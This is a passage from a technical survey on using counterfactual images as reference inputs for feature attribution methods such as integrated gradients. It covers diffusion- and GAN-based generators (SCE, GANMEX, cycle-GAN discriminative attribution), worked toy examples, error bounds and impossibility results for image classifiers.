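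Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress some of the classifier's signal. It could hide the features an auditor is looking for if the diffusion model doesn't associate them with the class. Some of these features do get through the filter. For example, counterfactuals for a classifier of young and old faces added glasses to make people look older. When the researchers edited glasses onto photographs of young people, the classifier's output moved towards "old" by 7.6%. Glasses are common among older people in photographs generally, so the diffusion model had probably learned the same association.

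### Bender and colleagues' criteria

Besides realism and a small distance from the input, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues had already asked, in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), that each counterfactual change only a few attributes and that the counterfactuals in a set change different ones. Bender and colleagues group such requirements under three criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explaining expert systems.

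Fidelity means the change is plausible and strongly affects the classifier's output. Understandability means only a few meaningful features change. Sufficiency means the explanation contains enough information to act on, which usually requires several different counterfactuals per input.

The fidelity criterion conflicts with the optimisation problem at the start of this section. Bender and colleagues argue that the nearest realistic input that changes the decision can still be an adversarial example, because a classifier's output also has small, accidental dips along the manifold. Suppose that the output falls steadily as a smile fades and reaches zero when the mouth is straight, except for a narrow dip below zero where the smile is still 90% of its original width. The nearest counterfactual is then a realistic face with a 90% smile, but it shows little about how the classifier generally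 responds to smiles.

Their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) is meant to avoid such dips. It trains a copy of the classifier to respond more smoothly and follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, but it stops only when the original classifier changes its decision. After every step, it restores the original pixels in regions that don't need to change. After finding one counterfactual, it blocks the directions that led there and searches for another.

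Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, three other diffusion methods. To detect adversarial results, they trained another copy of each classifier from a different random start. The table shows what percentage of the counterfactuals that changed the original classifier's decision also changed the copy's.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 92.6 |
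| Blond hair | 80.4 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 97.8 |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag that coincides with smiles | 55.9 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 100.0 |
| The same, vision transformer | 54.6 | 15.6 | 10.7 | 63.9 |
| Brightness of a square | 100.0 | 28.4 | 36.7 | 96.1 |
| Benign or malignant tissue | 29.2 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 100.0 |

All the older methods keep to the manifold in some way, yet in several rows most of their counterfactuals fail the test. This supports the claim that realism alone doesn't rule out adversarial examples. However, some of the high scores are based on few images. ACE changed the classifier's decision for only 3.4% of the images of squares, and SCE for only 53% of the tissue images. The test also favours SCE, which searches with one copy of the classifier and is then tested on another.

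A second test is less open to this objection. Four of the classifiers had learned a false cue, such as the copyright tag or the brightness of the background behind the square. A simulated user with perfect knowledge inspected the counterfactuals and corrected the training data, and the researchers then retrained each classifier. On the squares, correction based on SCE's counterfactuals removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors, compared with 9.3% for the next best method. On the tissue images, the figures were 22.0% and 16.3%.

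On the squares, removing the diffusion model from SCE lowered the share of counterfactuals that changed the copy's decision from 96.1% to 41.4%. With the diffusion model kept but the smoothing removed, the search changed the original classifier's decision for only 2% of the images.

### Requirements for a reference input

Bender and colleagues end by suggesting that counterfactuals could serve as reference points for attribution, but they don't test the idea. Later sections cover generators built for this purpose. A reference is used differently from an explanation that people look at directly, so some of the criteria above matter more for it and others less.

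Using a counterfactual as the reference for IG makes the requirement that irrelevant regions stay unchanged much stricter. A viewer can ignore a slightly altered background, but IG can give even a small difference a lot of credit if the slope is large. Reconstruction errors count as differences too. For their GANs and autoencoders, Dombrowski and colleagues keep these errors out of the comparison by comparing each counterfactual with the reconstructed original, not the original itself. Using such a counterfactual as the reference for the real photograph would bring the errors back, and the missing arm would be part of the explanation. SCE helps here because it restores original pixels, which makes the difference at those pixels exactly zero.

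Realism matters because choosing a reference by proximity alone can select an adversarial point. For the function $f = x_1 + 10x_2$, both the adversarial point (0.990, −0.099) and the counterfactual (0, 0) have an output of zero, so the attributions for (1, 0) sum to 1 in both cases. The adversarial reference assigns 0.99 to $x_2$, a feature that hardly varies in real data, while the counterfactual assigns the full 1 to $x_1$. The adversarial attribution correctly reflects the model's sensitivity to $x_2$, but it doesn't explain why the model's output differs between real inputs.

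The score must also change enough to be worth dividing up. A counterfactual just across the boundary leaves a total of about $f(x)$ to divide. One that the model assigns to another class with 99% confidence leaves a larger total, but part of it is evidence for the other class. If the search fails to change the decision, the attributions don't explain why the model chose one class over another.

Diversity and surprise are less useful in a reference than in an explanation. Rodríguez and colleagues consider it trivial to explain a smile classifier by removing the smile, so one version of their method blocks the latent directions that influence the classifier most. This helps uncover hidden biases. Blocking those directions would be a mistake when generating a reference, because the smile would be the same in the input and the reference, and the attribution method would give it no credit.

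## The argument for a counterfactual reference, premise by premise

Geiger and colleagues argue that a counterfactual is the right reference for medical images. They start from basic missingness, which requires only a near-neutral score, and replace it with a stricter condition that they call semantic missingness. For a class with logit $f$, a reference $x'$ has semantic missingness if

$$f(x') \approx 0, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{M}, \qquad \|x' - x\|_2 \ \text{is small},$$

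where $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold and $\|x' - x\|_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. So the reference must have a near-zero score, look like real data and resemble the explained input. Zeros, blurred copies and noise aren't realistic, and other patients' scans aren't close to $x$. A healthy version of the patient's own scan should meet all three conditions.

They add that IG's line would then run between two versions of the same scan, so its points would be more likely to stay on the manifold. This is plausible if the two versions are close. The manifold is curved, so a straight line between two realistic images generally leaves it, but a short line stays close to it.

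### Proposition 1: all the credit goes to the changed features

Geiger and colleagues first consider an ideal case, in which a perfect counterfactual $x^*$ has a neutral prediction and equals $x$ except on a minimal set $S$ of features causally responsible for the prediction. The difference $f(x) - f(x^*)$ depends only on the features in $S$. Their first proposition is that IG with $x^*$ as the reference gives no credit to any feature outside $S$, and that the credits within $S$ sum to $f(x) - f(x^*)$.

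The factor $x_i - x^*_i$ in the IG formula is zero for every $i$ outside $S$, so the credit there is zero. By completeness, all the credits sum to $f(x) - f(x^*)$, so the credits within $S$ must sum to that difference.

This proof uses only the fact that $x^*$ matches $x$ outside $S$, so the same result holds for any reference that matches $x$ somewhere. If we painted a black square over a healthy corner of a scan and used that image as the reference, IG would put all the credit on that corner. Geiger and colleagues say that a perfect counterfactual gives a map with "no spurious attributions", but this is true only if $S$ contains the right features, which the definition assumes.

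They also describe $S$ both as containing the features that differ between the patient's scan and a healthy version of it, and as containing the features responsible for the prediction. These descriptions need not agree, since the first is about the patient and the second is about the model.

Suppose that $f = t + m - 1$, where $t$ is 1 if the scan shows a tumour and $m$ is 1 if it carries a certain hospital's marker. The output is 1 for a scan with both, and removing either one lowers it to 0. A generator that produces a healthy version of the scan will remove the tumour and leave the marker, so IG will give the tumour all the credit and the marker none. The map will look reassuring even though the model relies on the marker as much as on the tumour.

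### Proposition 2: a bound on the error

Real generators don't produce perfect counterfactuals, so the second proposition covers approximate ones. It makes two assumptions. The gradient of $f$ must change by at most $L$ times the distance between any two points in the region spanned by $x$, $x^*$ and the reference $r$, and no slope along the integration lines may exceed $G$ in size. Then

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x; r) - \mathrm{IG}(x; x^*)\|_2 \;\le\; \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\,\|x - x^*\|_2 + G\Big)\,\|r - x^*\|_2 .$$

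To prove it, let $A(r)$ be the average gradient along the line from $r$ to $x$. IG is then $(x - r) \circ A(r)$, where $\circ$ means multiplying feature by feature, and the difference between the two attributions splits into two parts:

$$(x - x^*) \circ \big(A(r) - A(x^*)\big) \;+\; (x^* - r) \circ A(r).$$

Both integration lines end at $x$, so at position $\alpha$ they are $(1 - \alpha)\|r - x^*\|_2$ apart. The gradients at those points differ by at most $L$ times this distance. Averaging this bound over $\alpha$ gives $\tfrac{L}{2}\|r - x^*\|_2$, which limits the left-hand part. The right-hand part is at most $G\,\|r - x^*\|_2$ because no slope exceeds $G$.

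This proof doesn't require $x^*$ to be a counterfactual. With a black image in place of $x^*$, the same argument shows that references close to black give attributions close to those from black. The proposition establishes that IG changes gradually as its reference changes. This is useful if the perfect counterfactual is the right reference, but it isn't evidence for that assumption.

The proposition also compares upper limits on the error, not actual errors. Suppose the model is $f(a, b) = a$, which ignores $b$, the input is (1, 1), and the perfect counterfactual is (0, 1). The ideal credits are 1 and 0. The reference (0.5, 1) is only 0.5 away from the perfect counterfactual, but it gives credits of 0.5 and 0. The reference (0, −9) is 10 away but gives the ideal credits, because it differs from the perfect counterfactual only in $b$. Geiger and colleagues carefully describe the result as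 a tighter bound on the deviation, but their abstract goes further and claims guarantees that counterfactual references "yield more faithful attributions".

The assumption about $L$ fails for ReLU networks because their slopes jump at every kink. For example, such a network can compute $\max(a, b)$. For the input (1, 1) and the reference (0.01, 0), $a$ is the larger feature along the whole line between them and gets all the credit, 0.99. Moving the reference to (0, 0.01), about 0.014 away, gives all the credit to $b$ instead. A smooth network can behave almost as abruptly, in which case the bound holds but $L$ is too large for the bound to be useful.

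### The implanted tumours

To test the bound, Geiger and colleagues needed images with known true counterfactuals. They implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. The original version of each altered scan is its exact counterfactual. They moved the reference in small steps from this original to their generated approximations, and then to an image of zeros. As they did, the attributions gradually matched the tumour region less well.

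The good result at the start of this sequence is guaranteed. The exact counterfactual differs from the input only where the object was implanted, so all the credit goes there for any classifier, even one with random weights. The intermediate steps are more informative because they show that small errors in the reference didn't immediately ruin the map.

The test can't separate the effect of the reference's distance from the effect of the kind of change. Every step towards zeros adds differences in the healthy part of the brain, where credit counts as an error. A reference equally far from the true counterfactual, but altered only within the tumour, would produce no credit outside the tumour. Geiger and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to the generated counterfactuals for their real medical images. The attributions matched the annotated regions steadily less well on all three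 datasets, but noise changes every pixel, so this test has the same limitation.

### Is a counterfactual neutral, realistic and close?

Changing the predicted class doesn't make the score neutral. In one version of Geiger and colleagues' method, the search stops when the classifier is 99% confident that the scan is healthy. With two classes, this means log-odds of about 4.6 in favour of "healthy", while a neutral prediction has log-odds of 0. If the classifier was equally confident that the original scan was diseased, IG divides a log-odds difference of 9.2 among the input features, and half of that difference lies beyond the neutral point. The unaltered scans in the tumour experiment aren't neutral either, since the classifier was trained to classify them as healthy.

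The meaning of "near zero" depends on which output is being measured. A disease probability near zero means the classifier confidently predicts no disease, whereas log-odds of zero mean it is undecided. The logit of a single class can be near zero in either case, because the classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between logits. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes the reference in medXGAN, an earlier generator for medical images, as a counterfactual with the "additional constraint" that the output is about zero. A generator can therefore be designed to produce a neutral reference, but neutrality has to be an explicit requirement.

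A reference that the model confidently classifies as healthy may still be the better choice for a doctor who wants to know why the model chose "diseased" rather than "healthy". But the argument for using it then depends on the doctor's question, and no longer on the reference having a neutral score.

A counterfactual isn't automatically close to the original either. Geiger and colleagues include a distance penalty in their search formula but set its weight to zero. To keep the counterfactual close, they instead start from a reconstruction of the patient's scan and stop as soon as the classifier is confident enough. Semantic missingness also requires a reference close to $x$, while the error bound concerns references close to $x^*$. Two references can both be as close to $x$ as possible and still be farther from each other than from $x$.

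Realism is the only one of the three conditions that rules out adversarial examples, and not everyone wants to rule them out. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses the nearest adversarial example as the reference for IG, to explain a prediction by the closest part of the decision boundary. Such a reference has a nearly undecided prediction and is closer to $x$ than any realistic counterfactual. It is a reasonable choice for studying the boundary, but a poor one for a doctor who needs to recognise the difference between the two images.

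### Two equally good counterfactuals

The three conditions can also leave a tie, as in the product example from the first section. Let $f = ab$ with input (1, 1), and suppose every combination of zeros and ones occurs in the data. The output is zero whenever either feature is zero, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) are tied as the nearest zero-score inputs.

| Reference | Distance from the input | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
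|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1.41 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average over (0, 1) and (1, 0) | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the line from (0, 1), $b$ stays at 1, so the slope for $a$ is 1 throughout and $a$ gets full credit. On the line from (0, 0), both features equal $\alpha$, so each slope rises from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2.

Both nearest references fit the definition of a perfect counterfactual. One has $S = \{a\}$ and the other has $S = \{b\}$, and neither set can be smaller. Proposition 1 is true of both, so it supports two contradictory maps. The all-zeros reference is 1 away from the perfect counterfactual at (0, 1), while the other perfect counterfactual is 1.41 away. By the standard of Proposition 2, zeros are even a better approximation to one perfect counterfactual than the other perfect counterfactual is.

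Changing the units of $a$ breaks the tie, but for a bad reason. If we record $a$ in units half as large, the input becomes (2, 1) and the model becomes $ab/2$. Setting $a$ to zero is now a change of 2, while setting $b$ to zero is still a change of 1. The nearest counterfactual therefore sets $b$ to zero, and $b$ gets all the credit, even though the model behaves exactly as before.

This would matter in a clinic if a model diagnosed a disease only when two signs were present together. The generator could remove either sign to change the diagnosis to healthy, and the attribution map would then show only the sign it removed. Counterfactuals do better when the signs are redundant, meaning either is enough for the diagnosis, as in $f = a + b - ab$. The generator then has to remove both signs to bring the output to zero, and IG gives each 1/2.

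### More counterfactuals or a narrower question

One reply is to use several counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) computes Shapley values with a set of counterfactuals as the background instead of the training data. For the product, averaging over both nearest references gives credits of 1/2 and 1/2, which seem sensible.

The set must include counterfactuals that change different features, though. Geiger and colleagues also average IG over 50 counterfactuals per scan, and in one version they draw all 50 from around a single solution. If that solution removed $a$, most of its neighbours would probably remove $a$ too, and the average would repeat the one-sided map. As with training images, averaging hides the separate comparisons, so a reader can't tell from credits of 1/2 and 1/2 that changing one feature would have been enough. Two separate maps, each shown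 next to its counterfactual, would make this clear. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* notes that the closest boundary is only one segment of the decision surface, and tries to capture others by averaging gradients along the line to the input. This doesn't help for the product, because $b$ doesn't change on the line from (0, 1) and so gets no credit, whatever its gradient.

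The other reply is to accept that every attribution answers a contrastive question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* defends its background this way, arguing that people want to compare themselves with similar cases they could plausibly reach. On this view, the two maps for the product are compatible, because one explains why the output is 1 rather than what it would be without $a$, and the other does the same for $b$.

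This is the better reply, and it fits the earlier sections' account of what a reference does. But accepting it means giving up the claim that a counterfactual is the right reference in general. It also means a map is incomplete without the counterfactual next to it, because the reader needs the counterfactual to see which question the map answers.

### Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem

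Even with a clear contrast, people often want to use an attribution to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such predictions can be no better than guessing. They imagine a user who sees only the attributions for an input and must choose between two hypotheses about feature $j$, for example that the output rises or that it falls as the feature increases near $x$.

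The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including IG and Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's credit depends only on its own function. For any such method and any way of reading its scores, they show that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the other is true, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no way of interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than chance.

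The proof builds models that behave in opposite ways near $x$ but get the same score. Suppose a feature has the value 1, its reference value is 0, and the user cares about the range from 0.8 to 1.2. In this range, one model has a slope of 1 and another has a slope of −1. Both output 1 at the input. The user's question doesn't restrict the models outside the range, so we can extend both with straight lines to an output of 1 at the reference. By completeness, the feature gets $1 - 1 = 0$ in both models. With other lines, we could give it any score.

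This construction needs two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include such bends, as neural networks are. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that for linear models, by contrast, the gradient and a single prediction determine the whole model. The second is that the reference value lies outside the range the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this assumption mild because a typical reference is all zeros or a black image.

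A counterfactual is meant to be close to $x$, so it might violate this assumption and escape the theorem. Whether it does depends on the feature:

- If the feature is the same in $x$ and the counterfactual, the theorem doesn't apply, but the score is zero for every model and so still reveals nothing about the feature.
- If the feature changed by more than the range in question, the theorem applies in full.
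- If it changed by less, the theorem doesn't apply and the score can be informative. With a reference value of 0.9 in the example above, the rising model gives a score of 0.1 and the falling model gives −0.1.

Even in the last case, the score is guaranteed to be informative only if the counterfactual changes a single feature. That feature's score then equals the change in the output, by completeness. When several features change, as thousands of pixels do in most image counterfactuals, IG follows a line along which they all change together, and the slopes there may differ from the slopes when only one changes.

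The theorem also wouldn't apply to a method that dropped completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues for dropping completeness on other grounds, calling it overly restrictive and keeping only linearity. IG with a counterfactual reference is still complete, so it can't avoid the theorem this way.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. For IG, a reference with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at zero. The plain gradient and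 two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

The experiments didn't test a counterfactual reference, so they don't show whether one would help. They do show that the theorem describes a practical problem, at least for questions about small changes to single features. Changing a healthy-looking part of a scan could affect the diagnosis even if that part has a low score.

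Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply. Running the model on a counterfactual is also a direct query, and it shows for certain how much the output changes when the altered features change together. IG then divides that change among the features, and the theorem is a reason not to overinterpret this division.

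### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature can matter to a prediction because changing it would change the outcome, or because keeping it would preserve the outcome. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) call these necessity and sufficiency, and measure both with counterfactuals. To measure necessity, they let a generator change only that feature and count how often it finds a counterfactual. To measure sufficiency, they hold the feature fixed, let all the others change, and measure how much the success rate falls.

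Suppose that a model outputs yes when $ab$ is at least 1/2. At (1, 1), both features are necessary, because setting either one to zero changes the answer, and neither is sufficient. But with (0, 1) as the reference, IG gives $b$ no credit. If the model uses $a + b - ab$ instead, each feature is sufficient and neither is necessary, yet IG gives each 1/2 with (0, 0) as the reference. So IG from a counterfactual measures neither necessity nor sufficiency.

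Mothilal and colleagues give an example with a weak feature. A model outputs yes when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and the input is (1, 1). Lowering $x_1$ to 0.88 changes the answer, and so does lowering $x_2$ to 0.49. If a generator changed only $x_2$, IG would give all the credit to $x_2$, even though its coefficient is much smaller. This correctly describes the comparison with that counterfactual, but most readers would take it to mean that the model relies mainly on $x_2$.

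They applied their two measures to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, on 200 test cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three highest-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the other 17 together produced a counterfactual almost every time, so sufficiency was close to zero. LendingClub, a dataset of loans, was a partial exception because one feature, a grade that the lender had calculated from other information, dominated the predictions. Changing the grade alone was almost always enough to produce a counterfactual, but its sufficiency was still below 20%.

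These results are evidence against treating a high score as a sign that a feature decides the outcome, but they don't show that counterfactuals give better scores. Comparing one feature with 17 is also a hard test for the single feature, and necessity did rise with the score for most rankings.

Mothilal and colleagues also built attributions from counterfactuals by counting how often each feature changed across a set of them. The scores depended heavily on the generator. They compared DiCE, which rewards counterfactuals for differing from one another, with an older method that restarts its search from random points. On German-Credit, DiCE's two most important features in 98% of cases were ranked 13th and 18th by LIME, while the older method's top feature was ranked 16th by LIME. The two sets of scores agreed less with each other than the older method's scores did with those from LIME and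 SHAP. Counting changes isn't the same as running IG, but IG also gives no credit to a feature that the generator leaves unchanged. On this dataset, IG could therefore have credited quite different features for the same model, depending on which of the two generators was used.

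## References generated from a rival class

A counterfactual reference helps explain why the model gave one answer rather than another, and with more than two classes, someone has to choose which other answer to compare against. One-against-one attribution makes this choice explicit by explaining why the model predicted class A rather than a named class B. The more common one-against-all attribution explains why it predicted A rather than any other class. Three methods published between 2021 and 2024 construct their reference from the rival class.

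### Score differences from a black image

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a classifier of apples, oranges and bananas. Shape helps to tell an apple from a banana but not from an orange, which is also round, so the answer to "why apple and not orange?" should be the colour.

One could try to get that answer by keeping the black reference and attributing the difference between the two scores, $f_{\text{apple}} - f_{\text{orange}}$. IG's attribution for this difference is the "apple" attribution minus the "orange" attribution. Shih and colleagues argue that the "orange" attribution will be close to zero, because the "orange" probability stays near zero all the way from a black image to an apple, so the result is nearly the ordinary map for "apple".

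A toy model shows how this happens. Let $r$, $d$ and $o$ be 1 if a fruit is round, red and orange-coloured respectively, and 0 otherwise. The scores are $rd$ for an apple, $ro$ for an orange and $(1-r)d$ for a red chilli. The input to explain is an apple, (1, 1, 0), and IG attributes the score difference.

| Question | Reference $(r, d, o)$ | Credit to round | Credit to red | Credit to orange-coloured |
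|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why apple, not orange? | All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Why apple, not orange? | An orange (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Why apple, not chilli? | A chilli (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On the line from zeros to the apple, $o$ is always 0, so the "orange" score never changes and half the credit goes to roundness. With an orange as the reference, roundness gets no credit. The apple gets credit for being red and for not being orange-coloured, and a reference of zeros can't show the second of these. With a chilli as the reference, all the credit goes to the shape.

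The score difference sometimes works. For the chilli question, a reference of zeros gives the right pattern of credits (1, 0 and 0) because the "chilli" score rises and then falls along the line. The argument also depends on using probabilities, since a losing class can have a large logit. But on photographs of house numbers and small objects, Shih and colleagues found that maps from a zero reference hardly changed when they named a different rival.

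### GANMEX

Shih and colleagues look for the nearest counterfactual in the rival class $b$ by minimising a sum of three penalties:

$$x' = \arg\min_{u}\; \|x - u\| - \log R(u) - \log p_b(u),$$

where $R(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is a realistic image and $p_b(u)$ is the classifier's probability for class $b$. The classifier supplies $p_b$, and a GAN has to supply $R$.

GANMEX adapts StarGAN, a GAN whose single generator $G(x, b)$ translates an image $x$ into any class $b$. Besides the usual discriminator $D$, which judges whether an image is real, StarGAN trains a network of its own to recognise the classes. GANMEX puts the explained classifier in its place and keeps that classifier's weights fixed. With $a$ for the original class and $x' = G(x, b)$, the generator minimises

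$$\lambda_1 \log\big(1 - D(x')\big) - \lambda_2 \log p_b(x') + \lambda_3 \|x - G(x', a)\|_1 + \lambda_4 \|x - x'\|_1 .$$

The first term falls when the discriminator classifies the reference as real, and the second falls when the classifier becomes more confident that the reference belongs to class $b$. The third translates the reference back into class $a$ and penalises any difference between the result and the input. The fourth penalises the difference between the reference and the input. The third and fourth terms both use sums of absolute pixel differences, because squared differences tend to produce blurred images.

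The fourth term is needed because the third doesn't keep the reference close to the input. Shih and colleagues demonstrated this on digits coloured red, green or blue at random. A generator can turn every red digit green and every green digit red, and the round trip still restores the original. Without the fourth term, the references often changed colour.

Any method that needs a reference can use the generated image $x'$. IG starts its straight-line path at $x'$. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP compare the network's activations for $x$ with those for $x'$. Occlusion, which normally sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the change in output, instead sets each pixel to its value in $x'$. In each case the output is the score difference between $a$ and $b$. Expected gradients served as a competitor because it draws real images as references instead of using a generated one. Its references were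 restricted to training images of the rival class.

### GANMEX against the nearest training example

A simpler alternative is the training image of class $b$ nearest to $x$, though it may not be very near. The table shows average distances from the input.

| Images | GANMEX | Nearest training example | Random image of the rival class | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7.17 | 7.18 | 10.32 | 9.28 |
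| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.42 | 5.94 | 15.44 | 26.52 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 6.89 | 10.54 | 19.01 | 29.04 |

Generating a reference had no advantage over using the nearest training example for handwritten digits, which vary little. For house numbers, which differ in font, colour and background, the generated reference was much closer to the input. The remaining differences between the reference and the input matter because they appear in the attribution map. When images of apples and oranges were compared, some maps based on the nearest training example contained shapes that were only in the reference image.

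Shih and colleagues measured such errors using pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest. They treated each combination as a class, so two classes can differ in only the object or only the scene. The score is the average size of the attributions in the region the two classes share, divided by the average in the region where they differ, so lower is better.

| What differs | IG, zeros | IG, nearest training example | IG, GANMEX | Expected gradients |
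|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.459 | 0.610 |
| The scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.027 | 1.074 |

GANMEX did best in both rows, but a reference that matched the input throughout the shared region would score zero. When the scenes differed, even the GANMEX maps assigned slightly more attribution per pixel to the shared object than to the scene, so the generator must have altered the object too.

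Other tests suggest that most of the improvement came from using the rival class rather than from generating the image. One test, a form of pixel-flipping, inverts the brightness of the 100 highest-ranked pixels (higher scores are better). On handwritten digits, IG scored 0.614 with zeros, 1.249 with the nearest training example and 1.421 with GANMEX. On the small photographs, the scores were 0.298, 0.485 and 0.494, and expected gradients scored higher than all three, at 0.516. In a test that retrains the classifier after removing pixels, IG did better with the nearest training example (0.295) than with GANMEX (0.249).

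Shih and colleagues also ran the weight-randomisation test, described in the section on LRP, on the digit classifier. Maps from a zero reference still showed the digit, while those from GANMEX lost their structure, as they should. But randomising the weights also changed the GANMEX references, which would change the maps whatever the attribution method did. The test therefore shows that the whole procedure depends on the classifier, but it doesn't show that the attribution step does.

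A related experiment shows why the GAN should include the classifier being explained. When the GAN trained its own class recogniser instead, the references looked similar to GANMEX's, but randomising the classifier being explained changed neither the references nor the attribution maps. The references showed how the classes differ in the data, and the maps mostly showed the same differences.

These references can help explain a classifier's mistakes. When the correct class serves as the rival for a misclassified image, the reference shows a version of the image that the classifier would have got right. In the small photographs, maps made this way highlighted the pointed front of a ship that the classifier had taken for an aeroplane. Most of the computing time goes into training, which took between 5 and 24 hours per dataset on one graphics card. Generating a reference then took less than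 a tenth of a second. Shih and colleagues say that the method's limits depend on the number of classes, the number of images per class and the size and complexity of the images.

### Discriminative attribution

In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) worked with a network that could tell from electron-microscope images of fruit-fly synapses, the junctions between neurons, which of six neurotransmitters each synapse releases. Human experts can't do this, so the researchers could not check an attribution map against what an expert would look for. They wanted to learn from the network which visual features differ between synapses that release different neurotransmitters.

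The method trains a cycle-GAN for each pair of classes. Each cycle-GAN has two generators, one for each direction, trained so that translating an image to the other class and back restores the original, as in GANMEX's third term. The method uses the classifier only after this training, to discard any translated image for which the classifier's probability for the new class is below 0.8.

Next, they adapted several attribution methods to the pair of images. With $x$ for the real image, $x'$ for its translation and $f_b$ for the score of the new class, the version of gradient times input is

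$$\left|\, (x'_i - x_i)\, \frac{\partial f_b}{\partial x_i}(x') \,\right| .$$

The version of IG replaces the slope at $x'$ with the average slope on the line between the two images:

$$(x'_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_b}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \alpha(x' - x)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

This variant of IG follows a path from the real image to the counterfactual and explains the rise in the rival class's score. If there are only two classes and their probabilities sum to 1, the attributions equal those of ordinary IG for the original class with $x'$ as the reference, because one score rises by exactly as much as the other falls. With more classes, the two sets of attributions can differ.

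The map then has to pass a test on the classifier. The method keeps only the pixels above some threshold, which gives a mask $m$ with the value 1 inside the highlighted region and 0 outside. It copies that region from the real image into the counterfactual:

$$x_H = m \circ x + (1 - m) \circ x' .$$

If the region contains what the classifier relies on, the classifier should assign the hybrid $x_H$ to the original class $a$ again. The method tries many thresholds and picks the mask that best combines a small area with a large gain, $f_a(x_H) - f_a(x')$. It also closes small gaps in the mask and blurs its edges to avoid visible seams. The result is the smallest effective mask the map can produce, but some other region might be smaller still.

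The DAC score is the area under the curve of gain against mask size, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A high score means a small swap is enough to restore the original class.

Besides handwritten digits and synapses, the tests included two artificial datasets. In Disc-A, the network classifies pictures by whether the number of triangles is even or odd. In Disc-B, each picture contains two of three shapes, and the network identifies the missing one.

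| Map | Digits | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, ordinary reference | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| IG, counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Difference between the two images | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Ordinary IG did no better than chance on Disc-B, where the evidence is the absence of a shape. Using the counterfactual as the reference fixes this because the counterfactual contains the missing shape. An adapted version of GradCAM, which works on the network's internal feature maps, did best on the two artificial datasets, scoring 0.95 on each.

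The method in the fourth row ranks pixels by how much the generator changed them and ignores the classifier's gradients. It did as well as IG with the counterfactual on three of the four datasets. The gradients helped substantially only on the synapse dataset, where they separated the changes the classifier used from those it didn't.

The comparison with ordinary IG is also a little unfair, because the test swaps pixels between the same two images used to compute the new maps. Swapping pixels that are identical in both images can't change anything, so an ordinary map loses points for highlighting them even if the classifier relies on them.

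Because the cycle-GAN is trained without the classifier, it may also leave unchanged a feature that only the classifier relies on, like the hospital marker in the previous section. GANMEX's training rewards its generator for changing such a feature, though the generator may make an adversarial change instead.

Eckstein and colleagues name several other limits. The number of cycle-GANs grows with the square of the number of classes. Six neurotransmitters require 15, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would require 499,500. Images that fail to translate get no explanation, and leaving them out may bias the conclusions. GANs also tend to reproduce only part of the variety in their training data, so the method can miss differences that occur in the rest of the data.

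### From synapses to QuAC

Eckstein, Bates and colleagues later used the method for its original purpose in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (*Cell*, 2024). Their classifier was right for 87% of individual synapses and 94% of neurons. Ordinary attribution maps had highlighted areas too large and variable to interpret, so they used DeepLIFT with a cycle-GAN counterfactual as its reference. The smallest masks revealed subtle structural differences between synapses with different transmitters.

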